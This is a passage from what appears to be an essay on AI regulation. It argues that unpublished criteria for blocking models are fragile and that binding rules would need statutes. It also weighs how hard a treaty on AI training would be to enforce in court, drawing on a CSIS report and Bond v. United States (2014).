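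Unwritten criteria avoid this problem but create others. A company can't show that it met an unpublished test, and the public can't tell whether a model was blocked because it was dangerous or because its maker was out of favour. A president with other priorities could also end the practice overnight. Rules need a statute to survive a change of government, and people will go to court over what the statute means.

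Treaties are further off. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the AI Safety Summit of 2023 with a political climate that has since shifted sharply, in Washington and in international meetings. A treaty limiting AI training would probably depend on courts too, because it would have to bind private companies as well as governments, and that usually takes a domestic law and judges to apply it. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention to a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the car and doorknob of her husband's lover. The case was a domestic quarrel, and the ruling did the treaty no harm. An AI company that had trained a larger model than a treaty allowed would have far better lawyers, and the government would have to prove the size of the training run from the company's own records.
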